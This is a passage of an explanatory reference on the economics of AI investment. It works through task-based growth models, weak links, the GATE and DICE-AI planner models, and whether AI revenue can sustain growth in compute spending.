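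The economy gains at each step, but the suppliers of the automated task earn less, because its price falls faster than its use grows. The rebound condition applies here too, with a price elasticity of demand of roughly σ for a task that makes up a small part of the economy. The gain goes to the people who do the other nine tasks. Spending shifts towards the work whose productivity grows slowest, which economists call the *Baumol effect*, after William Baumol.

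Something similar happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power exploded over the same period. (The data probably end too early to include most of the AI boom.)

### More tasks or more machines

AI companies can escape this fall in income if their models keep taking on new tasks. The model by Aghion, Jones and Jones shows how. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, present a simple version in which machines can do a share b of all tasks and only people can do the rest. If σ is 0.5, and K machines and L workers spread evenly over their tasks, output is given by

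1/Y = b²/K + (1 − b)²/L.

Suppose there are 4 units of machines and 1 unit of labour.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Output | Income per unit of machines | Total wages | Machines' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.25 | 10% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 36% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |

Each machine earns more as machines take over more tasks, but building more machines for the same tasks reduces what each one earns. If machines do 60% of tasks and their number doubles from 4 to 8, output rises from 4.0 to 4.9, but income per machine drops from 0.36 to 0.13 and total machine income falls from 1.44 to 1.07. Investors in compute would therefore do badly if AI companies built many more data centres without finding new work for them.

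Wages in the table rise at first because people can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. Wages fall later, when so little work is left for people that they have to compete with machines. Trammell and Korinek describe a more detailed model by Korinek and Suh in which wages follow the same pattern.

At 80%, an extra worker and an extra machine add the same amount of output. Automating more tasks would then add no output until there were more machines.

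### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) applied a task-based model to the AI of the early 2020s and found a small effect on *total factor productivity*, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He used Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes. Under the theorem, the percentage gain in productivity equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average percentage cost saving.

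The estimate for ten years has three inputs:

- AI can do or assist with about 20% of the work in the US economy.
- Using it will be profitable within ten years for about 23% of that work.
- It saves about 27% of labour costs where firms use it, or 14.4% of total costs, since labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks.

Multiplying them gives

20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

The US economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year, so a 0.66% gain is worth about $210 billion a year by the end of the decade.

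How much of that could go to AI companies depends on whether the saving is counted before or after paying for the AI. In the theory, it is counted after. But the 27% comes from experiments that measured how much working time people saved, without subtracting the price of the AI. If the saving is therefore counted before payment, US customers could pay at most $210 billion without losing money, and at that price they would gain nothing from using AI.

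If the $210 billion is what customers save after paying for AI, AI revenue could be higher. The affected tasks have labour costs of about $780 billion a year, so even if AI replaced all of that labour, customers could pay at most about $570 billion a year for AI and still save $210 billion.

AI companies also sell abroad. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put labour income worldwide at around $50 trillion a year. If Acemoglu's inputs held everywhere, the gross saving would be

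20% × 23% × 27% × $50 trillion ≈ $620 billion a year.

That is probably too high for the world, because replacing labour saves less money in poorer countries, where wages are lower. If each dollar invested requires 31 cents of revenue, the figure given earlier, $620 billion could support about $2 trillion of data centres, provided that developers and customers kept none of it. The AI share of the hyperscalers' capex from 2025 to 2027 already comes to about $1.6 trillion.

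In this scenario the economy-wide return on capital barely changes. Even if AI's owners received the entire gross saving in the US, capital's share of income would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. Data centres could earn a normal return only if companies stopped building them fairly soon.

### Acemoglu's inputs against the evidence of 2026

Acemoglu's 27% **cost saving** is the best supported of his estimates. The study of 802 software developers described earlier implies that AI cut the labour needed for each pull request by about 32%, or by 12–15% on its stricter methods, and Acemoglu's figure lies between these. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, as in the earlier example, subtracting the $856 AI bill reduces the 32% saving to about 28%, so it matters little here whether the saving is measured before or after AI costs. But programming is one of AI's strongest areas, and the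 company was unusually keen on AI, so the average saving across all affected work could well be lower.

The 23% **profitable share** looks too low because it comes from a study of computer vision, in which firms had to pay for custom systems. Language models need less customization, and the cost of a given capability is falling several-fold a year. If price were the only obstacle, far more than 23% of suitable work should become profitable to automate within ten years. But mistakes and the cost of checking can still make a cheap model too expensive to use, as in the invoice example.

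The 20% exposure figure is also dated, because it describes what language models could do before agents could handle long tasks on their own. It also depends heavily on the definition of exposure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A small improvement in AI could push many jobs over that threshold at once.

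Comparing the saving implied by Acemoglu's three inputs with firms' spending gives a rough check on the inputs together. The Atlanta Fed's survey implies that US firms planned to spend about $280 billion on AI in 2026, more than the $210 billion gross saving that the inputs imply after ten years. Either the inputs are too low or firms are spending more than AI saves them. Both could be true, since only 37% of respondents in McKinsey's survey saw any effect on operating profit. The Atlanta Fed's figure may also include spending that never reaches AI companies, and Azhar's estimate for generative AI was only $110 billion.

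Because the method multiplies its three inputs, moderate changes to each can have a large effect on the result. Doubling all three raises the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 5.3%. Aghion and Bunel, in a reply that Jones and Tonetti cite, questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. Over ten years that compounds to about 7%, or $2.3 trillion a year in the US.

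Whatever inputs are used, the method counts only savings on work that people already do, so it misses new products and any acceleration of research. Hulten's theorem also becomes unreliable when the changes are large, as they would be if AI could do most cognitive work.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Jones and Tonetti consider much larger changes. They first measured how automation contributed to past US growth and found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from automating more tasks. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the same pace at the tasks they already did, productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

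The weak-link formula can be used to calculate how much output would rise if AI did an unlimited amount of certain work for free.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of output) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Their preferred σ is 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work raises output by only about 18%. They base this on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, and treat the estimates from those studies as an upper limit for σ. One review of the studies found an average of 0.3, but other estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. The table shows how much the output gain depends on σ.

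The 18% gain is also based on the assumption that the people who did the cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining jobs, and were as good at them as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% with the same capital. An accountant would need time to become an electrician, so the gain would probably start near 18% and grow as people retrained.

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which make further automation possible. Capital's earnings depend on whether machines can eventually do everything.

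| What machines can eventually do | Long-run growth | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| every task | explosive | rises to 100% |
| almost every task, with people's share shrinking towards zero | faster than today | stays at roughly 36% |
| all but 3% of tasks | falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year | falls to zero |

In the last row, machines do 97% of all tasks but their owners receive almost none of the income, which should worry investors. The supplier of the single unlimited task earned nothing for the same reason. When machines become so plentiful that adding more does not raise output, their rent disappears, and the income goes to the people who do the last few tasks.

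The return on capital rises with both capital's share of income and economic growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests a fifth of its output and that 5% of its capital wears out each year. If capital's share is 36%, steady growth of 3% a year gives a return of about 14% before depreciation. Growth of 10% gives about 27%, because the stock of capital is smaller relative to output. In the last row of the table, the return falls towards zero.

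How soon any of this happens depends on how fast machines improve. If they improve at the historical rate for private business, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. The three futures in the table look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could use growth figures to tell which one was coming. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. (No real income can be infinite, so the model must stop being a good description before then.)

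These numbers depend on some uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on machines' yearly advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. They also relied partly on introspection to choose 0.5% as the rate at which people improve, and they warn that their results are preliminary.

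Critics of task-based growth models mostly disagree with them about how quickly automation would speed up growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up substantially only once automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, thinks this could happen much sooner and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the divide between economists and AI researchers to their different views of weak links.

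Weak links don't rule out rapid growth for a few years. If AI made 30% of tasks free within two years, the 43% gain from the first example would mean growth of about 20% a year over that period. Potlogea and Ho report growth above 20% a year at a similar level of automation in GATE, a model by Epoch AI. But a single jump in output would support a boom in data centres only briefly, and the boom could continue only if AI kept taking over new tasks.

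### When machines can do every task

Trammell and Korinek review what happens if that process goes all the way. In the simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and output is

Y = A × K + B × L,

where A is the output of one unit of machines and B the output of one worker. Because machines no longer need people to work alongside them, adding more of them does not reduce what each one earns. The return on capital is A, however many machines there are.

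Machines can then build more machines without running short of labour. Their number grows each year by

s × A − d,

where s is the share of output that the economy invests and d is the share of machines that wear out. Suppose that a machine produces 40% of its own cost each year, that half of output goes into new machines and that 10% of machines wear out. The stock of machines grows by 10% a year, and output eventually grows at the same rate. If better technology raises A to 80%, growth rises to 30%. If A keeps rising, growth keeps speeding up.

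Labour's share of income falls towards zero because the number of workers stays the same while the number of machines grows. Nearly all income could then pay for capital. But capital includes robots, factories and power stations as well as chips, so only part of that income would go to compute.

Investors could earn a return of A elsewhere, so they would demand the same from a new data centre, and the high return would not make every data centre a bargain. Owners who had borrowed earlier at lower fixed rates would gain the most.

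Restrepo reaches a similar result for an economy in which compute can do all the work that is essential for growth. Output then grows in line with compute. People may keep some non-essential work, but their wages settle at the value of the compute needed to replace them, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

At first, such compute would be very scarce. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If AI software used compute as efficiently as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could do the work of about 10 million researchers, which is tiny compared with the billions of human workers. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so an hour on one would replace about an hour of human work. An employer who pays $40 an hour for that work would gain by renting the chip at any price below $40, and the example data centre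 needs only $2.96 an hour.

Those profits would attract more investment. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, 10 million virtual workers would become a billion in about five and a half years. As chips became plentiful, their rent would fall towards the cost of building and running them, and so would the wages of people they could replace. Owners would therefore earn exceptional returns mainly while chips were scarce.

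Land, energy or minerals could also limit growth. If machines can partly make up for a shortage of natural resources, growth continues but settles at a rate of

growth of technology ÷ (1 − capital's share of income).

If technology improves by 1% a year and capital earns 33% of income, output grows by 1.5% a year. If machines take over all of labour's share and natural resources earn the remaining 5%, capital's share rises to 95% and growth to 20%. But if machines cannot make up for a shortage of natural resources, growth slows, and the owners of those resources eventually receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income today.

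New kinds of work for people might delay full automation, as they often have in the past. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new work could prevent it forever, since machines that matched all of people's underlying abilities could do the new tasks too. People might keep some jobs because customers want a human, for example in childcare, sport or religious services.

The economy shows few signs of such a change so far. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked for several, including faster growth and a sharp rise in information technology's share of capital, and did not find them. Trammell and Korinek report that updating his tests to 2025 gives the same result. This is evidence against a gradual transition already being under way, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one, because if AI first speeds up research, ordinary economic data may change little until shortly before growth takes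 off.

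## How much investment the GATE model would justify

Most task-based models calculate the value of automation but not the cost of achieving it. GATE, a task-based model that Epoch AI released in March 2025, also models how spending produces AI capability, so it can calculate how much the world should spend on AI each year. For 2025, it calculated about $25 trillion, around 60 times the capex of the four largest hyperscalers that year.

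An imaginary *social planner* makes the spending decisions in the model. The planner controls the world economy and tries to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. The planner also divides computing power between training and serving.

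### From money to output

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), begins with the step from money to effective compute. Each year, effective compute, C, changes by

C × growth of software efficiency − C × δ + I × H × S.

Here δ is the share of chips that wear out, I is the value of newly installed chips at normal prices, H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of chips can perform, and S is software (or algorithmic) efficiency. Software improvements apply to every chip in use, while hardware improvements apply only to new ones. At the start, software efficiency grows by 70% a year (slower than the near-tripling that Ho and colleagues estimated) and 30% of chips wear out. Effective compute would therefore grow by about 40% in the first year even if nobody bought new chips.

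Research makes both kinds of efficiency grow faster, but with sharply diminishing returns. Doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only about a tenth, so 70% a year becomes 77%.

More effective compute allows larger training runs, which automate more tasks. Let X be the size of the largest training run, increased by an allowance for models that reason longer before they answer. The share of tasks that AI can do is

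f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(X ÷ X₀) ÷ log(X₁ ÷ X₀).

In GATE, the share of tasks automated stays at 10% until X reaches X₀, then rises to 100% at X₁. By default, X₁ is 10^36.5 operations and X₀ is roughly a million times smaller, so each tenfold increase in X between the two automates about another 15% of tasks.

Reaching X₀ requires a training run with about 200 times as many operations as the largest run at the start of the simulation. The planner could do this in about a year, because the chips available for AI can already perform about that many operations a year and the planner can devote them all to one model. In reality, rival developers divide the chips between many models and also need them to serve customers.

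Effective compute that does not go to training runs *digital workers*, each of which does the work of one person. Replacing a person at the hardest task takes a billion times as much compute as at the easiest. People and digital workers add up within each task that AI can do, and total output is

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35,

where K is ordinary capital, A is a constant, and L combines all labour tasks using the weak-link formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.6. The planner then consumes the output or reinvests it, and the loop starts again.

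### The cost of building quickly

Chip factories take about two years to build, so GATE makes chips more expensive when the planner orders many at once. If the planner adds a fraction x to the stock of chips within a year, the average new chip costs

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] ÷ 8x

times its normal price.

| New chips in a year, as a share of the stock | Average cost compared with the normal price |
|---|---|
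| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

Doubling ordinary capital in a year multiplies the cost by only 1.5. The steeper curve for chips is a judgement about how hard it is to expand their supply chain, and no data establish its exact shape.

Because of these *adjustment costs*, the planner's $25 trillion mostly pays for building quickly. Suppose the world's AI chips would cost $500 billion to replace (an invented figure). Doubling the number of chips within a year would cost $5 trillion. If the planner spent all $25 trillion on chips, it would get only about $870 billion worth at normal prices, and the rest would go towards overcoming bottlenecks.

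### The default results

An investment of $25 trillion is about 24% of world output. *GATE* puts world saving at around 27% of output, so AI would absorb nearly all the money that now pays for houses, roads and factories, unless people consumed much less.

Economic growth passes 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho find that growth above 30% a year, a common definition of "explosive" growth, requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks.

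A rough calculation shows where such growth comes from. Suppose AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30%, digital workers are plentiful, and people move to the remaining tasks. Before any new investment in ordinary capital, output rises by a factor of

(0.9 ÷ 0.7)^1.65 ≈ 1.51,

where the exponent is 0.65 ÷ (1 − σ). Over two years, that is growth of 23% a year. With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, it is 12% a year. GATE's assumption about weak links therefore matters a good deal, but stronger weak links would still leave growth at several times its recent average of about 3%.

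### Why the planner spends so much

The planner in the GATE model spends heavily to bring automation sooner. Potlogea and Ho explain this by pointing to the roughly $50 trillion a year that workers around the world earn, much of which AI would capture if it could do every task.

For example, suppose that AI will be able to do all work in 15 years and will then add $50 trillion a year to world output. If extra spending now brings that date forward by two years, the world gains $50 trillion in year 13 and again in year 14. At a discount rate of 10%, those gains are worth

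$50 trillion ÷ 1.1^13 + $50 trillion ÷ 1.1^14 ≈ $28 trillion

today. Spending $25 trillion to get them would be worthwhile, even though nothing comes back for 13 years.

The 10% rate is close to the 9.4% that GATE's planner would use if consumption per person grew by 3% a year (5% + 1.45 × 3% ≈ 9.4%, by the interest rate formula given earlier). If people expected consumption to grow much faster, the rate would be higher and early investment less attractive.

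Labour income is an imperfect measure of the planner's gain, because the planner gains only from extra output, and moving $50 trillion of wages from workers to the owners of AI does not itself add any. In GATE, a digital workforce as productive as the human one would double the supply of labour and multiply output by 2^0.65 ≈ 1.57, adding about $63 trillion a year. So $50 trillion a year is a reasonable estimate of the gain if full automation is possible.

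### Three optional brakes

GATE's default results were so extreme that its developers added three optional features that slow the model down.

- *Research spillovers.* Rivals copy much of what a company discovers, so companies do less research than would be best for everyone. In the simulations by Potlogea and Ho, the planner acts as if each research dollar counted for ten cents, and never finds out that it counts for more.
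- *Investor uncertainty.* The planner sees a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can eventually do them all. Only a training run large enough to pass the 30% mark reveals which is true.
- *No reallocation of workers.* People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other work, so the remaining tasks hold back output as much as possible.

Spillovers alone barely change investment in 2025, but spillovers and uncertainty together reduce it from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. With all three effects included, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

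The second brake on investment is weaker than it may seem. It still assumes a 50% chance of full automation, which is optimistic by most economists' standards, and a planner who knows exactly how much compute full automation would take.

### The planner's return and the private return

Potlogea and Ho treat these results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They say they cannot fully explain the gap between modeled and actual spending. Their possible explanations include future regulation, special taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of robots for physical tasks, and investors' tendency to follow one another. Investors might also see flaws in GATE that its developers have missed.

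A simpler explanation is that the planner counts every gain in consumption, whoever receives it, while a company counts only the revenue it can keep. As in the invoice example, competition can leave most of the gain with customers.

The table continues the example above, with each row adding one more assumption. The inputs are illustrative.

| What the investor counts | Value today of automation two years sooner |
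|---|---|
| the whole gain, certain to arrive in about 15 years | $28 trillion |
| …but with only a 50% chance that full automation is possible | $14 trillion |
| …and the investor keeps a fifth of the gain | $2.8 trillion |
| …and full automation is 30 years away instead of 15 | $0.7 trillion |

The last figure is close to what the four hyperscalers are spending in 2026. None of these assumptions is extreme, so companies could spend a small fraction of GATE's optimal investment and still make sensible decisions for their shareholders.

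The spillover brake applies only to research, so it does not capture this difference. When GATE's planner buys chips, it still counts everything that customers gain from them. The brake's small effect is therefore poor evidence that the private return is close to the planner's.

In the third row of the table, society would gain from spending up to $14 trillion, but companies would stop at $2.8 trillion. The world would be investing too little, yet no investor could make money by investing more. (There is a force in the other direction too, since a company also counts revenue that it takes from rivals, which the planner would ignore.)

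For the same reason, GATE cannot rule out a bubble. Potlogea and Ho suggest that, if the model is even roughly right, current investment is too cautious rather than a bubble. But it could be both, because AI can be worth more to society than it costs and still lose its investors money, as in the invoice example. GATE has no prices, wages or interest rates, so it cannot show whether data centre owners would make a profit.

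GATE's feedback loop also depends on the output of the whole economy. The planner can pay for chips by cutting back on housing or consumption, so AI never has to earn enough to pay for the next round of chips.

### What GATE's developers and critics doubt

Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), calls it unrealistic that the model immediately gives AI a fifth of world output, which was the model's figure at the time. Potlogea and Ho think the world economy is extremely unlikely to grow by 23% in 2027, as it does in the default simulation. Actual growth in 2027 will not test the model's account of automation, though, because nobody made the investment that was supposed to produce the 23% growth. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says that the results are not its forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. It also warns that the software can fail to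 find the best plan for some settings.

The compute needed for full automation is especially uncertain. GATE's default comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and users can choose values from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a 100-million-fold range.

Delays in moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations, according to research by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that *GATE* cites. With GATE's default settings, full automation would take a training run of about 10^30 operations even if software became 10,000 times more efficient, the most those settings allow. The model leaves out data-movement delays and assumes that developers never run short of training data.

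Potlogea and Ho relay further objections from sceptics of fast growth. GATE leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology, and it assumes that software can do physical work without robots. A company with market power might also restrict supply to keep its prices high, so the digital workforce would grow more slowly than in the model.

Some AI researchers think GATE is too cautious. AI might improve its own software very quickly without many more chips, but GATE allows this only if the whole economy grows by something like 1,000% a year. The model also holds total factor productivity constant, so AI never speeds up research outside computing. Including either effect would probably bring automation sooner, but fast software progress could also greatly reduce the number of chips automation needs, so it is unclear whether the best level of investment would rise.

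Criticism from both sides does not make the model's result a fair average. The sceptics mostly question how soon investors would get anything back, and delay greatly reduces the value of returns at any normal discount rate. In the example, moving full automation from 15 years away to 30 cuts the value of speeding it up by about three quarters.

### The investment path in DICE-AI

Comparing GATE with a second model gives an idea of how much of GATE's result comes from its assumptions about AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In the resulting model, DICE-AI, a planner also chooses how much to invest, and AI raises both productivity growth and capital's share of income.

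Ye and colleagues compare two scenarios. In the modest one, AI resembles earlier information technology and makes output per person 4% higher by mid-century and 14% higher by 2100. In the transformative one, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and by 2100 output per person grows by 4.1% a year instead of 1.8%.

With weak climate policy, the best level of AI investment in the modest future is about 2.0% of output in 2050 and 3.3% in 2100. In the transformative future it is 5.1% in 2100, or 12.7% if governments limit warming to 2°C. (Climate damage reduces what AI capital can earn, so preventing the damage makes AI a better investment.)

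Ye and colleagues do not give dollar amounts for AI investment in 2025, so I estimated the DICE-AI ranges below roughly by dividing their figure for climate spending by the ratio of climate spending to AI investment. The ranges are wide because both published numbers are heavily rounded.

| Model | Best AI investment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| GATE, default | $25 trillion |
| GATE, with spillovers and uncertainty | about $16 trillion |
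| DICE-AI, transformative AI | roughly $14–30 trillion |
| DICE-AI, modest AI | roughly $2–9 trillion |

In both GATE and DICE-AI, a planner who expects AI to transform the economy invests enormous sums early, so GATE's figure is not a quirk of one model. But both planners count gains that no company could collect, which weakens the agreement as evidence. In DICE-AI, building quickly also adds no cost, and AI capital wears out no faster than other capital, although real chips do.

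Even in the modest future, the planner would have spent several times what the hyperscalers did in 2025. This is more surprising, because Ye and colleagues deliberately assume a smaller effect on productivity over the first ten years than Acemoglu does. The planner probably spends more than the companies because a lasting rise in productivity benefits everyone for generations, while a company can charge for it only until its rivals catch up.

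When AI both speeds up innovation and automates tasks, the share of output going to AI falls at first and rises later. Faster innovation alone would make the share start high and fall, because good ideas get harder to find. Automation alone would make it rise, because the benefits of automation build up slowly.

These results also depend heavily on how much weight the planner gives to the future. Using the average discount rate that economists recommended in a survey, Ye and colleagues value AI's economic gains in the modest future at about 7% of consumption. The gains are worth 3.7% with the higher rate that Nordhaus has used for climate policy, and 47% with the very low rate in the Stern Review, a British report on climate change. Investors who demand 10% a year would probably value the same gains at less than 3.7%, even before subtracting the part that customers keep.

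## The conditions under which AI revenue sustains compute growth

Unlike GATE's planner, companies that want to grow without outside finance can spend only what their customers pay them, so their growth depends on how much revenue each round of compute brings in. The small model below is this reference's own illustration of that link. It makes three assumptions:

- When effective compute rises by 1%, AI revenue rises by β%. In other words, β is the elasticity of revenue with respect to effective compute.
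- Companies spend a fixed share of their revenue on compute.
- Algorithmic efficiency and the compute that a dollar buys both grow at steady rates, whatever companies spend.

Let *g*, *a* and *h* be the yearly growth rates of revenue, algorithmic efficiency and compute per dollar. These are logarithmic rates, which add up when the quantities themselves multiply. (Something that triples every year has a rate of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.) Spending grows as fast as revenue, so physical compute grows at *g* + *h* and effective compute at *g* + *h* + *a*. Revenue grows β times as fast as effective compute, so

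*g* = β(*g* + *h* + *a*), which gives *g* = β(*a* + *h*) ÷ (1 − β).

Suppose efficiency triples each year, roughly as in the earlier estimates, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. A dollar then buys 4.2 times as much effective compute as the year before, and spending can grow each year by a factor of 4.2^(β ÷ (1 − β)).

| β | Yearly growth in spending if efficiency triples | Yearly growth if efficiency only doubles |
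|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.4 | 2.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.6 | 8.6 times | 4.7 times |
| 0.8 | 311 times | 61 times |

When β is low, most of this growth comes from better technology. If β is 0.2, revenue grows 1.33-fold a year with flat spending and 1.43-fold a year when revenue is reinvested. If β is 0.4, reinvestment raises annual growth from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold.

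The steady rate becomes very sensitive to β as β approaches one, but the last row is not a realistic forecast. Growth takes many rounds to reach the steady rate, and each round takes about 18 months if that is the time between ordering compute and using it. If β is 0.8 and revenue starts out growing 1.8-fold a year, its growth rises to 5-fold a year after one round and 11-fold after two. Shortages of chips or power would probably limit growth by then. If β is one or more, there is no steady rate, and each round of growth is faster than the last.

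The hyperscalers' capex is growing by about 80% in 2026. Revenue could sustain that pace if β is at least 0.29. If β is only 0.2 and outside investors fund continued 80% growth in spending, revenue grows about 50% a year, so spending per dollar of revenue rises by a fifth each year.

The formula also says nothing about where spending starts. About $550 billion of the four hyperscalers' 2026 capex is for AI, while Synergy's estimate of AI cloud revenue is $224 billion a year. If half of that revenue went on compute, it would cover a fifth of the spending. With spending frozen at $550 billion, revenue would need nearly three years to catch up if β is 0.4, and five and a half if it is 0.2. (Capacity already on order and AI's contribution to advertising would shorten the wait.)

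### How strongly revenue responds to compute

Nobody has measured β directly, but dividing the growth rate of revenue by that of effective compute gives a rough idea.

For the industry, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. With efficiency tripling, effective compute grew about 7.8-fold. The Atlanta Fed's survey found that US firms expected to spend 52% more per employee on AI in 2026 than in 2025. That implies a β of

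ln 1.52 ÷ ln 7.8 ≈ 0.2.

Individual developers have done much better. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. If effective compute at both companies grew 11-fold a year, as it did for notable models, β was about 0.5 for OpenAI and 0.9 for Anthropic.

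Combining two other estimates gives a β of about one for the leading developer. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope at which a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the AI Futures Project found that the leader's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points. Using the AI Futures Project's more cautious forecast instead gives a β between 0.75 and 0.9.

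All these figures are probably too high because they are calculated as if compute caused every increase in revenue, including increases that came from better marketing or from customers slowly learning to use AI.

A single developer's β can exceed the industry's because the developer can take customers from its rivals. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion. If both raise their effective compute tenfold, each might earn $25 billion, which is a β of 0.4. If only one does, it might win most of the other's customers and earn $40 billion, a β of 0.6.

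Falling prices also lower the industry's β. If additional compute were used only to do more of the same work, β would be 1 − 1/η, where η is the price elasticity of demand. For the whole market in the short run, η is probably below 1, which would make β negative, so a positive β would have to come mainly from better models and new uses.

Whether revenue rises with compute use also depends on how customers pay. A $20-a-month subscriber who starts using AI ten times as heavily still pays $20, although the provider's cost rises roughly tenfold, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Developers therefore limit how much subscribers can use. Customers who pay by the token pay more when they use more compute.

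### Steady growth and acceleration

In the model above, revenue can pay for 2.6-fold growth every year without growth ever speeding up. This depends on efficiency and hardware improving on their own. If both stopped improving (*a* = *h* = 0), growth would eventually stop.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter test. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour. It requires AI, or the money it earns, to improve the technology faster and faster.

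One way this could happen is through *experimental compute*, which developers use to try out new methods before a full training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In the long run, efficiency then grows in proportion to compute. If the two grow at equal rates, the self-financing formula becomes

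*g* = 2β*h* ÷ (1 − 2β).

Spending now grows 1.25-fold a year if β is 0.2, slower than before, because a slow-growing compute budget also slows research. If β is 0.4, it grows 3.8-fold a year, faster than before. Growth starts to accelerate at a β of 0.5 instead of 1.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study feedback loops in an economy with several research sectors. Ideas get harder to find in each sector, and these diminishing returns slow growth, but two loops counteract them. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, as when better chips speed up software research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

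To combine the loops, one can list them in a *feedback matrix*. Each entry gives the percentage by which yearly additions to one input rise when the stock of another input rises by 1%. Take an invented example with two inputs, algorithmic efficiency and compute:

| | Effect on yearly efficiency gains | Effect on yearly compute purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more efficiency | +0.5% | +0.4% |
| 1% more compute | +0.4% | +0.5% |

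If both stocks rise by 1%, the yearly additions to each rise by 0.9%. Because the additions grow less than the stocks, percentage growth slows. If the two cross-effects were 0.6% instead of 0.4%, the additions would rise by 1.1% and growth would speed up, although neither stock's growth could speed up by itself.

The 0.9 and 1.1 are the *dominant eigenvalues* of the two matrices. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular mix of inputs, and the dominant one is the largest. Growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue is above one.

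Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, led to a singularity (infinite output in a finite time) within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six-year figure does not indicate when that automation might arrive.

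### The three loops in Cunningham and colleagues' condition

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to AI alone. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds up three loops:

*uq* ÷ (1 − *d*) + *v*(*t* + *b*) + *vq*(*e* + *k*) ÷ (1 − *d*) > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity:

- *u* is how much faster algorithms improve when AI is more capable.
- *q*, *t* and *b* are how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data.
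- *v* is how much output or revenue rises with capability.
- *e* and *k* are how much faster algorithms improve with more experimental compute and with more compute for running AI researchers.
- *d* is how much faster algorithms improve when they are already more efficient. It has to be below 1 for the formula to apply.

In the core loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. This loop does not depend on revenue from customers. Dividing by 1 − *d* accounts for how past discoveries help or hinder new ones.

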